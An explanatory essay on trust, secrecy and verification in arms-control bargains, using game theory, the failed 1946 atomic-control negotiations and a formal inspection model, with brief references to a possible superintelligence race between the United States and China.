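# Trust, secrecy and international agreements on dangerous technology

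## Why rivals who would gain from restraint may still race

In an international agreement on a dangerous technology, each state gives up something it could build or use, on condition that the others do the same. Governments have tried to strike such bargains over warships, poison gas and atomic weapons, and they are now starting to discuss advanced artificial intelligence in similar terms. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

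Agreements on restraint often fail even when both sides would benefit from them, partly because rivals lack reliable information about each other. A government deciding whether to hold back has to judge what its rival has built and what it plans to do next, and the rival usually has reasons to hide both.

### Trust and the security dilemma

Trust between states is a belief that the other side would rather keep an agreement than exploit it, held strongly enough to act on at some risk. The core of this definition comes from the political scientist Andrew Kydd. Wheeler (2008) pairs it with Kydd's definition of mistrust, the belief that the other side would rather exploit cooperation than return it. Trust does not require affection, since two governments can detest each other's politics and still be right to think that the other would rather keep an agreement than break it.

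Trust also differs from the confidence that comes from verification, which means checking whether another party is keeping an agreement, for example through inspections, satellites or seismic stations. A government whose inspectors have watched a rival dismantle its missiles knows that those missiles were dismantled, without having to judge the rival's intentions. It still needs trust about anything the inspectors could not see and about what the rival will do in the future.

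Wheeler thinks Kydd's notion of trust is too thin. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Hollis, Wheeler distinguishes predicting what others will do from expecting them to do what is right, and objects that a purely self-interested partner will cheat as soon as it benefits from doing so. The objection is fair for promises between people, but Kydd's notion is probably more useful for arms agreements because an analyst can express it as a probability. It does leave a government exposed if the rival's interests shift.

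Even a government with no hostile plans can frighten its neighbours. In the classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) argues that many of the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they respond in kind. Britain, for example, needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid any coast and cut off any colony. When Germany built a big fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, argued that German naval superiority would open Britain to conquest, while no British victory at sea would bring British forces nearer Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain but the British fleet already threatened Germany's colonies and trade.

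The dilemma is worse when officials do not notice it. Jervis quotes a 1949 Senate hearing in which the US secretary of state, Dean Acheson, agreed that only a nation planning aggression had cause to fear the new North Atlantic Treaty. Officials who reason this way will take the other side's alarm as evidence that it plans aggression. The opposite mistake can be more harmful. British leaders in the 1930s, influenced by their view of how the First World War began, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy.

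### Two games

Whether reassurance can do any good depends on what a government would do if it were certain that its rival would hold back.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each government gets its best outcome by racing while its rival holds back, and it also does better to race if its rival races. Both therefore race, although both would prefer joint restraint. Reassuring a government that its rival will hold back does not help, because the government would take advantage of that restraint by racing.

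In an assurance game, a side that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too. Each side most wants joint restraint, and racing makes sense only if it doubts the other will hold back. Jervis uses an older name, the stag hunt, from a story of Rousseau's. If all the hunters keep to their posts, they will trap a stag and eat well. If one runs off after a rabbit, that hunter gets the rabbit and the rest get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but each will stay only if they expect the others to stay. A hunter who voices suspicion makes matters worse by giving the others a reason to leave first.

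The table gives one government's payoff in each game. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured such things for a real case.

| Outcome for this government | Assurance game | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 4 | 3 |
| It races, the rival holds back | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It holds back, the rival races | 0 | 0 |

If the rival holds back with probability p, restraint in the assurance game is worth 4p on average, because it yields 4 if the rival holds back and 0 otherwise. Racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint does at least as well as racing only if 4p is at least 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. A government that puts the chance at 60 per cent will therefore race, even if its rival also prefers mutual restraint. In the prisoner's dilemma, restraint is worth 3p and racing 2 + 2p, so racing is better even if the rival is certain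 to hold back.

Now suppose that monitoring gives warning of cheating, early enough for the deceived government to recover some ground. Its payoff for holding back against a racer rises from 0 to 1. Restraint is then worth 1 + 3p, and the threshold drops to 1/2. The government with the 60 per cent estimate now holds back, although its opinion of the rival has not moved at all. (The sum leaves out whatever the monitoring itself gives away.)

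More generally, the threshold is the loss from being caught unprepared, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain from joint restraint over racing alone. The loss is the difference in payoff between "both race" and "it holds back, the rival races". With the first set of numbers, the threshold is 2/(2 + 1), or 2/3. Diplomats can lower it by reducing the loss or by making joint restraint worth more. For example, raising the payoff from joint restraint from 4 to 5 again gives a threshold of 1/2.

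Jervis puts most weight on how much a state would lose if its rival cheated. A state that could survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does instead of reacting to the first ambiguous sign of menace. The size of this loss was the central issue in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country's margin of safety was wide enough to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe. Breaking one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because each side then risks little at any step and sees how the other behaved before taking the next.

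Here p is the probability that the rival will actually hold back, which can be lower than the probability that it prefers joint restraint. A rival that sincerely prefers restraint may still race because it doubts the other government. Suppose a government is 90 per cent sure that its rival prefers restraint, and thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that such a rival would feel safe enough to act on that preference. Then p is 63 per cent, just under the 2/3 needed for restraint, so the government races. Its decision depends as much on how far it thinks the rival trusts it as on what it thinks the rival prefers.

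People often dispute which game a real case resembles, and officials can settle the question without noticing. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on railways near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. The memorandum favoured building after comparing three cases, in which Britain alone built a line, Russia alone built one, or both did, but it left out the case in which neither built. Repetition also makes the games harder to tell apart. When the same rivals face each other indefinitely, a prisoner's dilemma comes to look much more like an assurance game, because one successful deception gains little compared with the years of cooperation it would lose.

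*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies the distinction to a race for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. It classes the race as an assurance game (which it calls a "trust dilemma") because the technology itself is dangerous. That classification depends heavily on the danger. A government that expects to control what it builds and to profit from being first would see the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma instead. There is also some doubt about who is racing. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), only Washington has so far promoted the story of such a race, which could provoke Beijing into one, much as one hunter's suspicion leads the others to leave their posts.

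### What governments keep secret

Secrecy affects these sums in different places, depending on what a government hides.

One side may hide its capabilities, such as how many bombs it has, what a plant can produce, or how well an unreleased AI model performs. This mostly affects how much warning its rival gets. If the rival does not know how advanced those capabilities are, it cannot tell how badly a deception would hurt it.

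A state may hide its intentions, such as its war plans or whether it would sign a treaty in good faith. Openness about intentions is harder to achieve, because a government cannot show them to visitors as it can show a factory. Jervis points out that leaders also cannot vouch for their successors.

Governments also conceal negotiations, and sometimes the resulting agreements. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement on atomic cooperation in August 1943 and did not publish it, as Wu (1972) recounts in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress. A year later they extended the arrangement to the postwar period. When the British asked for practical help under it in April 1946, President Harry Truman refused, mainly because the arrangement could not have stayed secret under the United Nations Charter.

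Finally, offices of one government keep secrets from each other, usually through compartmentalisation, a rule that people inside a secret project learn only what their own task requires. Truman got a full briefing on the atomic bomb only after Roosevelt's death, though he had been vice-president. Under compartmentalisation, the officials who estimate a danger and those who negotiate about it may be working from different facts.

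A state can be open in one of these respects and closed in another. In 1946 the United States published a good deal of atomic science but kept its production methods secret. The Soviet Union took part in public talks on controlling the bomb while secretly building one with the help of espionage at Los Alamos (Summerscales 2026, *The Race to Nonproliferation*).

### The attempt to control atomic energy, 1944–1949

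Those talks grew out of proposals made before the bomb existed. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) begins with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who met Churchill in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. Bohr urged the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open negotiations on international control, which then meant placing atomic energy under a world body with powers of ownership, licensing or inspection. In September, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two senior managers of American wartime science, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They proposed sharing the science, keeping manufacturing and military details secret, and setting up international inspections.

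American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. On 15 November, the United States, Britain and Canada declared that they would share basic atomic science with all nations but withhold industrial know-how until safeguards existed, because much of what is needed to produce atomic power is also needed to make bombs. In Moscow in December, the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. The General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote, and asked it for proposals on exchanging scientific information, confining atomic energy to peaceful uses, eliminating atomic weapons, and protecting states that complied from those that cheated.

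To prepare the American position, a committee led by Acheson, then under secretary of state, appointed five consultants, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their chairman was David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal development agency. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 16 March 1946) is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. The consultants had set out to design an inspection system but concluded that inspection alone would not be enough. Peaceful and military work had most steps in common, so a nation running its own plants could switch to making bombs at will. Inspectors would have to know as much as the operators they were watching, and a single plant for separating uranium by diffusion would need about 300 inspectors.

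They proposed instead an Atomic Development Authority, an international body that would own the world's uranium and thorium, run every plant capable of serving a weapons programme, and do its own research. Nations would keep the safer activities, under licence. Inspection would be much simpler, because anyone else running a dangerous plant would be in breach, whatever the stated purpose. The Authority would spread its plants among countries so that no single power would control them all if the scheme collapsed.

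Barnard and colleagues wanted the Authority to take control of raw materials before anything else. Acheson's committee, in its covering letter, sketched production plants as the next stage and explosives as the last. Information would follow a similar schedule:

- During the UN discussions, the United States would release enough theory for other delegations to judge the plan. The committee reckoned that this might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year out of five.
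- Once governments had founded the Authority, it would receive most of the remaining science.
- Production know-how would follow when the Authority was ready to run plants, and bomb design only at the end.

The plan required the United States to stop making bombs at some stage, but it set no date and let the American government choose the stage.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American case, which he did on 14 June 1946. His speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), kept the Authority but reduced its control over industry. The Authority would own or manage only activities "potentially dangerous to world security" and license and inspect the rest. Zaidi and Dafoe read this as moving mining and refining towards private firms. Baruch's main addition was that the treaty would set penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants, and that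 no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to protect a violator. He justified acting quickly by estimating that a state which seized such a plant could have a bomb within twelve months.

The plan specified that governments would first agree on a system of control, put it into effective operation and set punishments for violations. Only then would bomb-making stop, existing bombs be disposed of, and the Authority receive full information on how to produce atomic energy. One of the Authority's first jobs would be to survey uranium and thorium, so, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, the Soviet Union would have had to reveal secret information about its resources before the United States gave up anything comparable.

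Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse order, with a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons first and the machinery of control later. According to *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, an N.Z. Press Association newspaper report of the speech, signatories would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violations within six. Meanwhile, two committees would study the exchange of scientific information and ways of preventing harmful uses. The veto would stay "in any circumstances".

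Neither side moved far. In July Gromyko told a committee of the commission that the Soviet Union could not accept the American proposals as a whole or in their separate parts. According to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, he added at a private meeting on 31 July that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, and that cooperation among nations was the only guarantee of control. That summer Congress wrote the American order of steps into law. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 forbade sharing information on the industrial uses of atomic energy with other countries until Congress had declared, by joint resolution, that enforceable safeguards were in place.

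The commission's scientists did agree, in a report in October, that they could find no scientific reason to think effective control technically impossible. The Soviet member called even this conclusion hypothetical, because the information behind it, most of it American, was "limited and incomplete".

At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved a report based largely on the American proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Security Council could not agree on the report and sent it back. The commission rejected twelve Soviet amendments in 1947 and reported an impasse in May 1948. The United States and the Soviet Union kept working on bombs throughout. The American stock grew from fewer than 20 bombs in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, by Zaidi and Dafoe's figures. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The American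 government announced the test on 23 September, and the General Assembly suspended the talks in November.

### Three views of secrecy

Historians still argue about why the 1946 plan failed, and people who draw lessons from it for other technologies tend to hold one of three views.

Some, following Bohr, believe that openness must come first because secrecy produces much of the fear that drives a race. In their view, governments that keep their secrets while they bargain feed the suspicion they hope to overcome. Others think that checking can replace trust, as it does in the worked example when warning lowers the threshold. They face the transparency–security trade-off, in which monitoring open enough to prove compliance may also reveal what an enemy needs to attack or to gain an edge. A third group defends secrecy because it keeps dangerous knowledge from spreading and sometimes lets negotiators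 make concessions that they could not make in public.

Much of the disagreement is factual: whether secrecy leads governments to misjudge their rivals or they would do so anyway, who gains power inside a government when fewer people may see the evidence, and whether scientists who talk across borders can build trust that their governments lack. Knowing how far a rival has progressed might slow a race or speed it up. With AI, it is also unclear whether inspectors could check compliance with a rule without taking secrets from the company or state they inspect. The 1946 proposals put the steps in opposite orders, and they leave open whether governments must trust each other before making an agreement or can build trust by keeping one.

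## The view that openness must come first

The early arguments for openness came from inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb. Niels Bohr put them to Roosevelt in a memorandum of July 1944, and Bohr (1950), in *Open Letter to the United Nations*, published long extracts from it after the talks on international control had collapsed. Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) wrote *The Franck Report* at the project's Chicago laboratory two months before the government used the bomb. The most senior official to adopt this view was Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Five weeks after Hiroshima, Stimson (1945), in *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, urged a direct approach to Moscow.

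### The argument

All of them expected the secret to be short-lived. Franck and colleagues pointed out that British, French and German physicists knew the fundamentals, and that Soviet physicists had understood them by 1940. After the war, the project's own staff would disperse to universities, where many would keep working on related problems. Cornering the world's uranium would not help either, because a country as large as the Soviet Union almost certainly had ore of its own. They thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American head start and eight to ten to catch up fully. Stimson estimated four to twenty years, but thought the timing mattered much less than whether the Soviet Union would be a willing partner by then.

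This part of the argument held up well, since the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. Spies at Los Alamos helped, so the date does not show how fast Soviet physicists would have worked unaided, but secrecy fails whether the information leaks or rivals work it out themselves.

Supporters of this view also argue that secret work frightens rivals into racing. The scientists could draw on their own experience. American physicists had pressed for a bomb because they feared that Germany was building one, and that fear lasted until the last day of the war in Europe, although the German effort never got far. Stimson predicted that the Soviet Union would react in the same way. Britain and the United States already held the weapon as a bloc, and he warned that unless they invited the Soviet Union in, it would begin a "secret armament race of a rather desperate character". He also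 thought that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would only deepen Soviet suspicion.

Bohr concluded that customary safeguards would not be enough to protect a treaty's members against secret preparations. The treaty would have to give everyone full access to scientific discoveries and open every major technical enterprise, military as well as industrial, to international control. He told Roosevelt that governments would hardly consider such concessions unless each of them received a guarantee of common security in exchange.

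Bohr wanted to start talks early because, he argued, no government could be sure "of the sincerity of the intentions of the others" until they had discussed what each would concede. The first conversation did not have to give anything away. In a second memorandum, of March 1945, he suggested asking each ally only what its attitude would be if physics fulfilled the prospects that scientists everywhere already knew in outline. But once one side's preparations were well advanced, such an approach would look like an attempt at coercion, which no great nation would accept.

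Stimson compared two risks. He admitted that he might be "gambling on their good faith", and that if he lost, the Soviet Union might get its bombs a little sooner. If the United States made no approach, relations might sour for good and there might never be a lasting agreement. In terms of the assurance game, he thought the loss from being deceived was small, because the monopoly was ending anyway, so even a modest chance of Soviet cooperation justified the offer. He went further in claiming that trust changes the person who receives it: "the only way you can make a man trustworthy is to trust him". He supported this claim, his best-known line, only with the experience of a long life, but his comparison of risks does not depend on it.

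Under Stimson's proposal, the United States would stop making and improving bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to do the same. It would also impound its existing bombs if all three promised not to use one without the others' consent. Stimson put most weight on how the Soviets were approached. The offer had to come from Washington, with British backing, because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a scheme from an assembly that included many small nations. In July he had asked Truman whether it could be safe to share the bomb with a police state. By September he had decided that demanding political reform first would cause resentment and make agreement less likely.

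Nobody in this group proposed relying on promises. Franck and colleagues wrote that "only lack of mutual trust, and not lack of desire for agreement" stood in the way, but they insisted on real controls because no nation could stake its existence on other nations' signatures. One method was to ration uranium ore so tightly that nobody could separate enough material for bombs. If nations trusted each other more, they could mine as much as they liked while inspectors tracked every pound.

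The Chicago scientists also opposed dropping the bomb on Japan without warning. They argued that a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and suddenly used it would find it hard to persuade anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished. They preferred a demonstration in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations. But they favored this openness only if an agreement on control seemed possible. If control looked hopeless, they thought the government should probably avoid even a demonstration, so that other countries would enter the arms race late and "on the basis of guesswork".

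In 1944 Bohr asked for private consultation, with openness to follow under a common guarantee. In a May 1948 memorandum for Secretary of State George Marshall, he instead proposed that the United States offer mutual openness at once, before any agreement on atomic energy. He thought even a refusal would be useful, because a government that refused would be admitting that it doubted its own cause.

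This is the weakest part of Bohr's case. A government may refuse to open its country because it is planning an attack or because visitors would see how weak it is, and outsiders can't tell which. Bohr partly conceded this in 1950, when he wrote that openness would demand more of countries that were building new social systems "in temporary seclusion". His open letter also appealed to public opinion in every country, but public opinion could do little where the state decided what people read. The letter first came out in Russian 35 years later, as Suvorov (1985) noted in an introduction to it, *On the publication of Niels Bohr's "Open Letter to the United Nations"*.

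### How Roosevelt and Churchill received Bohr

Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May 1944 went badly. In lectures that The New York Review of Books published in 1964, Robert Oppenheimer recalled that Churchill's scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, had done nothing to prepare the prime minister. Churchill and Cherwell began bickering, and Bohr could hardly speak. Roosevelt was more welcoming, and Bohr left their long talk in August greatly encouraged, but he had probably misread it. Roosevelt had a reputation for never disagreeing with people to their faces, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, who think the visit mainly made him wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

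On 19 September Roosevelt and Churchill initialled a short note at Hyde Park, Roosevelt's home. In the text, given in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, they began by rejecting the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb project, which the British code-named tube alloys. They ended by ordering enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

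Bohr wanted openness to begin confidentially, between governments. As Oppenheimer explained, Bohr wanted Roosevelt or an envoy to talk privately with Stalin about the dangers ahead and the need for an open world. A public explanation would follow only once the leaders understood each other and a bomb existed.

Others had misunderstood Bohr too. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records a White House meeting on 22 September at which Roosevelt asked how far the project had trusted Bohr. Cherwell described Bohr's ideas, and Bush came away believing that they involved disclosing the bomb at once, threatening Germany with it, and keeping the peace afterwards under joint British and American control. The last idea is close to the opposite of what Bohr had written. Bush did vouch for Bohr's discretion. The next day he and General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that Bohr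 was unlikely to be indiscreet, as Bush told Conant in Atomic Archive's *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (1944).

Bush thought that a close atomic partnership with Britain, formed without considering the rest of the world, might badly damage relations with Russia. He did not say so because Cherwell was in the room and he had not yet had a chance to advise the president privately. He and Conant were disturbed to learn that Roosevelt had discussed the postwar arrangement at length with the British before consulting Stimson or anyone else concerned with it. After Roosevelt died, American officials had no authenticated text of the Hyde Park note, so Stimson had to ask London for one. Churchill sent a photographic copy, as recorded in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*.

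Secrecy had thus left Roosevelt and Churchill poorly informed about the proposal. Better briefing might have helped with Roosevelt, but probably not with Churchill, who at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 still opposed telling Stalin anything.

### Controlling uranium instead of knowledge

Some of Bohr's thinking reached American policy in 1946 through Oppenheimer and the other consultants who wrote the Acheson–Lilienthal Report. Their plan for an Atomic Development Authority relied on the fact that uranium, as Barnard and colleagues explained, is the only substance found in nature in any abundance that can sustain a chain reaction. Thorium can also yield an explosive, but only with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. A nation without uranium could not make a bomb, however much it knew, so if the Authority controlled the ore, governments could let the knowledge circulate.

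The historian Alex Wellerstein, whom Summerscales quotes, traces the plan's design to Oppenheimer's belief that international control could not be based on secrecy. Barnard and colleagues wrote that under the plan American security would depend less and less on keeping other nations ignorant, and that once it was fully working "there will no longer be secrets about atomic energy".

Sharing information also had a practical purpose, because delegates to the United Nations commission had to know enough about the field to see that nobody was withholding anything important. The consultants compared what this would require with a recent review of the project's secrets, which had sorted them into three classes: material to release at once, material to release eventually, and material to keep unless international control existed. The first talks required about a third of the second class and nothing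 from the third, so the opening disclosure was modest.

The design had technical faults. Summerscales notes that by the 1950s uranium had proved more plentiful than expected, which made control of the mines unworkable. The consultants also planned to supply national power plants with "denatured" material that nobody could use in a bomb, but Zaidi and Dafoe point out that material cannot be denatured in this way.

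Bohr had a different complaint, according to Oppenheimer's lectures in the New York Review of Books. He thought the report did not focus squarely enough on abolishing secrets. Under the consultants' plan, openness would arrive in stages as the Authority took over mines and plants. Bohr thought openness had to come earlier, to create the confidence that would make control possible. In 1948 he hoped Marshall would tell the United Nations that the United States favoured doing away with secrets, given proper safeguards, but Marshall did not do so.

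### Could more openness have saved the 1946 plan?

The evidence on Stalin is against the view of Franck and colleagues, which implies that the 1946 talks failed because two governments that both wanted a deal could not trust each other. Zaidi and Dafoe, drawing on historians of Soviet policy, conclude that after August 1945 Stalin was fully committed to his own bomb. He does not seem to have feared the weapon's destructive power or an arms race, because he expected to catch up or to make up the difference with larger conventional forces. He also opposed letting foreign inspectors into the Soviet Union. They could have located plants and mines for the Americans to attack, and contact with outsiders might have weakened the regime.

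Soviet officials also treated scientific openness as something to exploit. In November 1945, Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, reported to Stalin on a mission to Copenhagen (Wilson Center Digital Archive, 1945). According to the report, Bohr's well-known support for the international exchange of science had given "grounds" for sending a team to get information about the bomb from him. The team's cover story was that it was looking for equipment the Germans had taken from Soviet institutes.

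A government that wants a bomb whatever its rival does is in a prisoner's dilemma, and reassurance cannot help. Gromyko, the Soviet delegate in 1946, said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building a bomb. His reason, in a remark that Zaidi and Dafoe take from the historian David Holloway, was that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." A leader who preferred joint restraint but had no hope of it would have acted in the same way, so Gromyko's testimony does not establish what Stalin would have done if he had expected something else of Truman.

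The order of the stages in the American plan gave Stalin good grounds for that expectation. Zaidi and Dafoe call it a hidden American veto, because the United States could have broken off after the early survey of raw materials, keeping its arsenal and knowing where Soviet resources were. Barnard and colleagues had told American readers that if the scheme collapsed during the transition, the United States would still be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". The State Department had published their report, so Soviet officials could read this too. When *Pravda* first attacked the Baruch Plan in detail, it concentrated on the stages and asked why the Americans could go on making bombs.

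Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, made the same criticism. In his view, Moscow could bargain only with two things the Americans did not know, which were how far Soviet atomic research had got and how much uranium and thorium the Soviet Union had. The United States had a stock of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around half the globe. The plan asked Moscow to reveal both pieces of information at once, after which Washington would decide whether to proceed.

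Wallace was attacking Baruch, but his point is also a problem for Bohr's proposal. Mutual openness does not require the same sacrifice from both sides. A weaker state gets some protection from its rival's ignorance, and it loses that protection when it lets inspectors in. Bohr's partial answer was that the countries with the lead should make the first offer because they had the most valuable information to give. An American offer of that kind would at least have required the stronger side to give something up first.

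In December 1945 the State Department drew up a less rigid plan, under which one stage could begin before the previous one had finished. James Byrnes, the secretary of state, left key passages on stages out of the version he presented in Moscow. Truman was upset and made him put them back. Byrnes had come to support cooperation only after finding that the bomb gave him no leverage over the Soviets, which lends some support to Stimson's warning about carrying the bomb on the hip.

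The dispute over the Security Council veto took up much of the 1946 talks, and several American critics thought it pointless. Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Wallace all argued that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by going to war, regardless of the Council's rules. Zaidi and Dafoe agree, and add that Baruch had oversold the issue at home until he had little room to compromise. Summerscales, by contrast, treats the loss of the veto as the most important change Baruch made. The two judgements are compatible. The veto could not have stopped a war, but the Soviet government believed that the Americans had an unfair advantage in the Council, and the veto was its main protection there. Baruch could probably have dropped the demand to remove the veto without much harm to American security, but the quarrels over stages and inspection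 would have remained.

Washington did not want the agreement very much either. Many officials thought the United States needed the bomb to defend Europe after bringing most of its soldiers home, and some believed the monopoly gave them diplomatic power. Most looked no more than a decade ahead and expected the United States to keep its lead. Baruch and his advisers would accept international control only if it required no substantial American compromise. *The Baruch Plan*, Wu's study for Congress, also faults the United States for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, by mid-1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda, as the Soviets were. By then each government's distrust of the other was largely accurate, and more trust would have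 been a mistake.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer, better-informed and more transparent policymaking would probably not have saved international control. They think it would have taken a very different history, and they list some possibilities:

- The Soviet Union accepts a junior place beside the United States, perhaps under new leaders after Stalin dies in the autumn of 1945.
- The two powers' interests clash less in Europe and Asia.
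- They are equal in both conventional and atomic arms, so that a symmetrical bargain is easier to find.
- Leaders on both sides look much further ahead and are far more worried about an arms race.
- The United States stops the Soviet programme by coercion or a preventive attack.

The list does not include less secrecy. Parity and a milder rivalry would have changed what each side stood to gain from cheating, which matters more than what each side knew about the other. Only the fourth possibility comes close to Bohr's hope that a frank conversation about the danger would change how leaders saw their interests.

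### The approach that nobody tried

Defenders of Bohr can reply that 1946 was not a fair test of his advice. Bohr wanted to approach the Soviet Union privately, while it was an ally and before the bomb existed. The United States instead made its proposal publicly, ten months after Hiroshima, in a United Nations commission, a setting Stimson had warned against. Oppenheimer complained in 1948 that the United States had failed to engage Moscow directly at the highest level, and that its leaders preached openness while guarding their secrets.

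The United States had nearly approached the Soviet Union earlier. In June 1945 the Interim Committee, which Stimson had set up to advise on atomic policy, agreed that the president should raise the future of atomic energy with Stalin at Potsdam. Truman spoke to Stalin there, leaving his interpreter behind to keep the conversation casual. He said that the United States had a powerful new weapon and was thinking of using it against Japan, but he did not mention international control. By Truman's account, Stalin wished him luck.

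This reply has some force because Zaidi and Dafoe's verdict is about 1945 and 1946, and they say Stalin fully committed to building a bomb in August 1945, after the United States had used one. An offer in 1944 would also have given away little by revealing the project's existence, because Soviet intelligence already had sources inside it. If Stalin knew what his allies were building, he had reason to conclude from their silence that they meant to keep it from him, and a frank word from Roosevelt might have changed his mind.

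However, the Soviet Union had started its own programme during the war, and Stalin would have disliked foreign inspectors as much in 1944 as in 1946. A private conversation would have done nothing about the coming quarrels over Poland and Germany. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said that nothing he knew of Stalin gave "any shred of hope" that an early approach would have worked. He still thought it worth trying, partly because it might have freed Americans from their own "delusions about the effectiveness of secrecy".

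An approach to the Soviet Union in 1944 would probably not have prevented a Soviet bomb, but little would have been lost by trying. Stimson's comparison of risks supports making such an offer even when the chance of success is small.

Soviet archives can narrow this argument, but they cannot show how Stalin would have answered an offer that nobody made. They can show when he made his decisions, what Soviet agents had delivered by 1944, and how his government judged the American proposals. Historians already believe that Moscow put forward the Gromyko Plan for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme, without expecting Washington to accept it. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that historians have written far less about the Soviet side than the American, although new documents appear regularly. The papers of Soviet diplomats may help little, because Stalin seems to have made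 the decisions on atomic diplomacy largely by himself. A record of what he expected from Roosevelt before August 1945 would be more useful, since it might show whether he wanted a bomb regardless of what the Americans did.

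## The view that checking can replace trust, unless it exposes too much

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) that a state can always prove it is not arming by giving its rival enough access to its territory. The rival would detect any cheating at once and respond, so "there is no need for trust", and it would not matter whether either side had aggressive aims. By this reasoning, if inspectors could have watched every Soviet mine and plant after 1946, American officials would not have needed to know what Stalin wanted.

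If that is right, the rarity of arms control is puzzling. Governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2016, or 2.2 per cent of world output, and rivals who agreed to arm less could settle their disputes on the same terms for less money. The usual explanation is that each side fears secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman think this is incomplete, because a government that fears cheating can ask for inspections. They instead point to a transparency–security trade-off, in which inspections thorough enough to catch cheating may also show the inspecting side how to win a war.

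### A model of arming and inspection

In their model, state A monitors and state B might arm. The two bargain over disputed issues in repeated rounds. In each round, A either offers B a settlement or takes a costly step against it, such as an invasion, sanctions, a coup attempt or an arms build-up of its own. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. If B accepts, it then decides whether to invest in new arms. If an investment succeeds, both states learn of it immediately. If it fails, B has to invest again to keep trying, and A may or may not find out about the attempt, though it never gets a false alarm.

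Without a deal, B stays closed and tries to arm, and A puts up with this, arms in response or attacks. In a deal, B agrees not to arm and A offers it better settlements in return. If A catches B cheating, the deal is over. A deal without inspections is possible only if

δ[λ + τc(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[Wn − Vp]

The values in this table are illustrative.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| δ | Weight on the next round's payoffs, relative to this round's | 0.9 |
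| λ | Chance that one round of investment succeeds | 0.1 |
| τc | Chance that A detects a failed investment while B is closed | 0.20 or 0.05 |
| S | Surplus: what the two states together gain from a deal, compared with having none | 2 |
| k | B's cost of investing for one round | 0.1 |
| Wn | B's expected payoff from conflict once it has the new arms | 7 |
| Vp | B's expected payoff once A has caught it and the deal has ended | 1 |

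Each round is worth 1 to the two states together, so with a discount factor δ of 0.9, the whole future is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. If the lack of a deal leads to a conflict worth 7 to A and 1 to B, the conflict destroys 2, which is the surplus a deal would save.

The right side of the condition is B's temptation to cheat. Success would improve B's position by 6, so the temptation is 0.9 × 0.1 × 6, minus the cost of 0.1, or 0.44. The left side is what B stands to lose. A can offer B at most the whole surplus, which B forfeits if its investment succeeds, or if it fails and A detects it. If A detects 20 per cent of failed attempts, the chance of this is 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.28, and the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.28 × 2, or 0.504. That exceeds 0.44, so the deal holds. If A detects only 5 per cent, the expected loss falls to 0.261 and the deal fails. The break-even detection rate is about 16 per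 cent.

A 20 per cent chance of detection in each round adds up, because B would usually have to invest for several rounds. If B kept trying, it would have a 36 per cent chance of getting its new arms before A caught it. With a 5 per cent chance of detection in each round, that figure would be 69 per cent.

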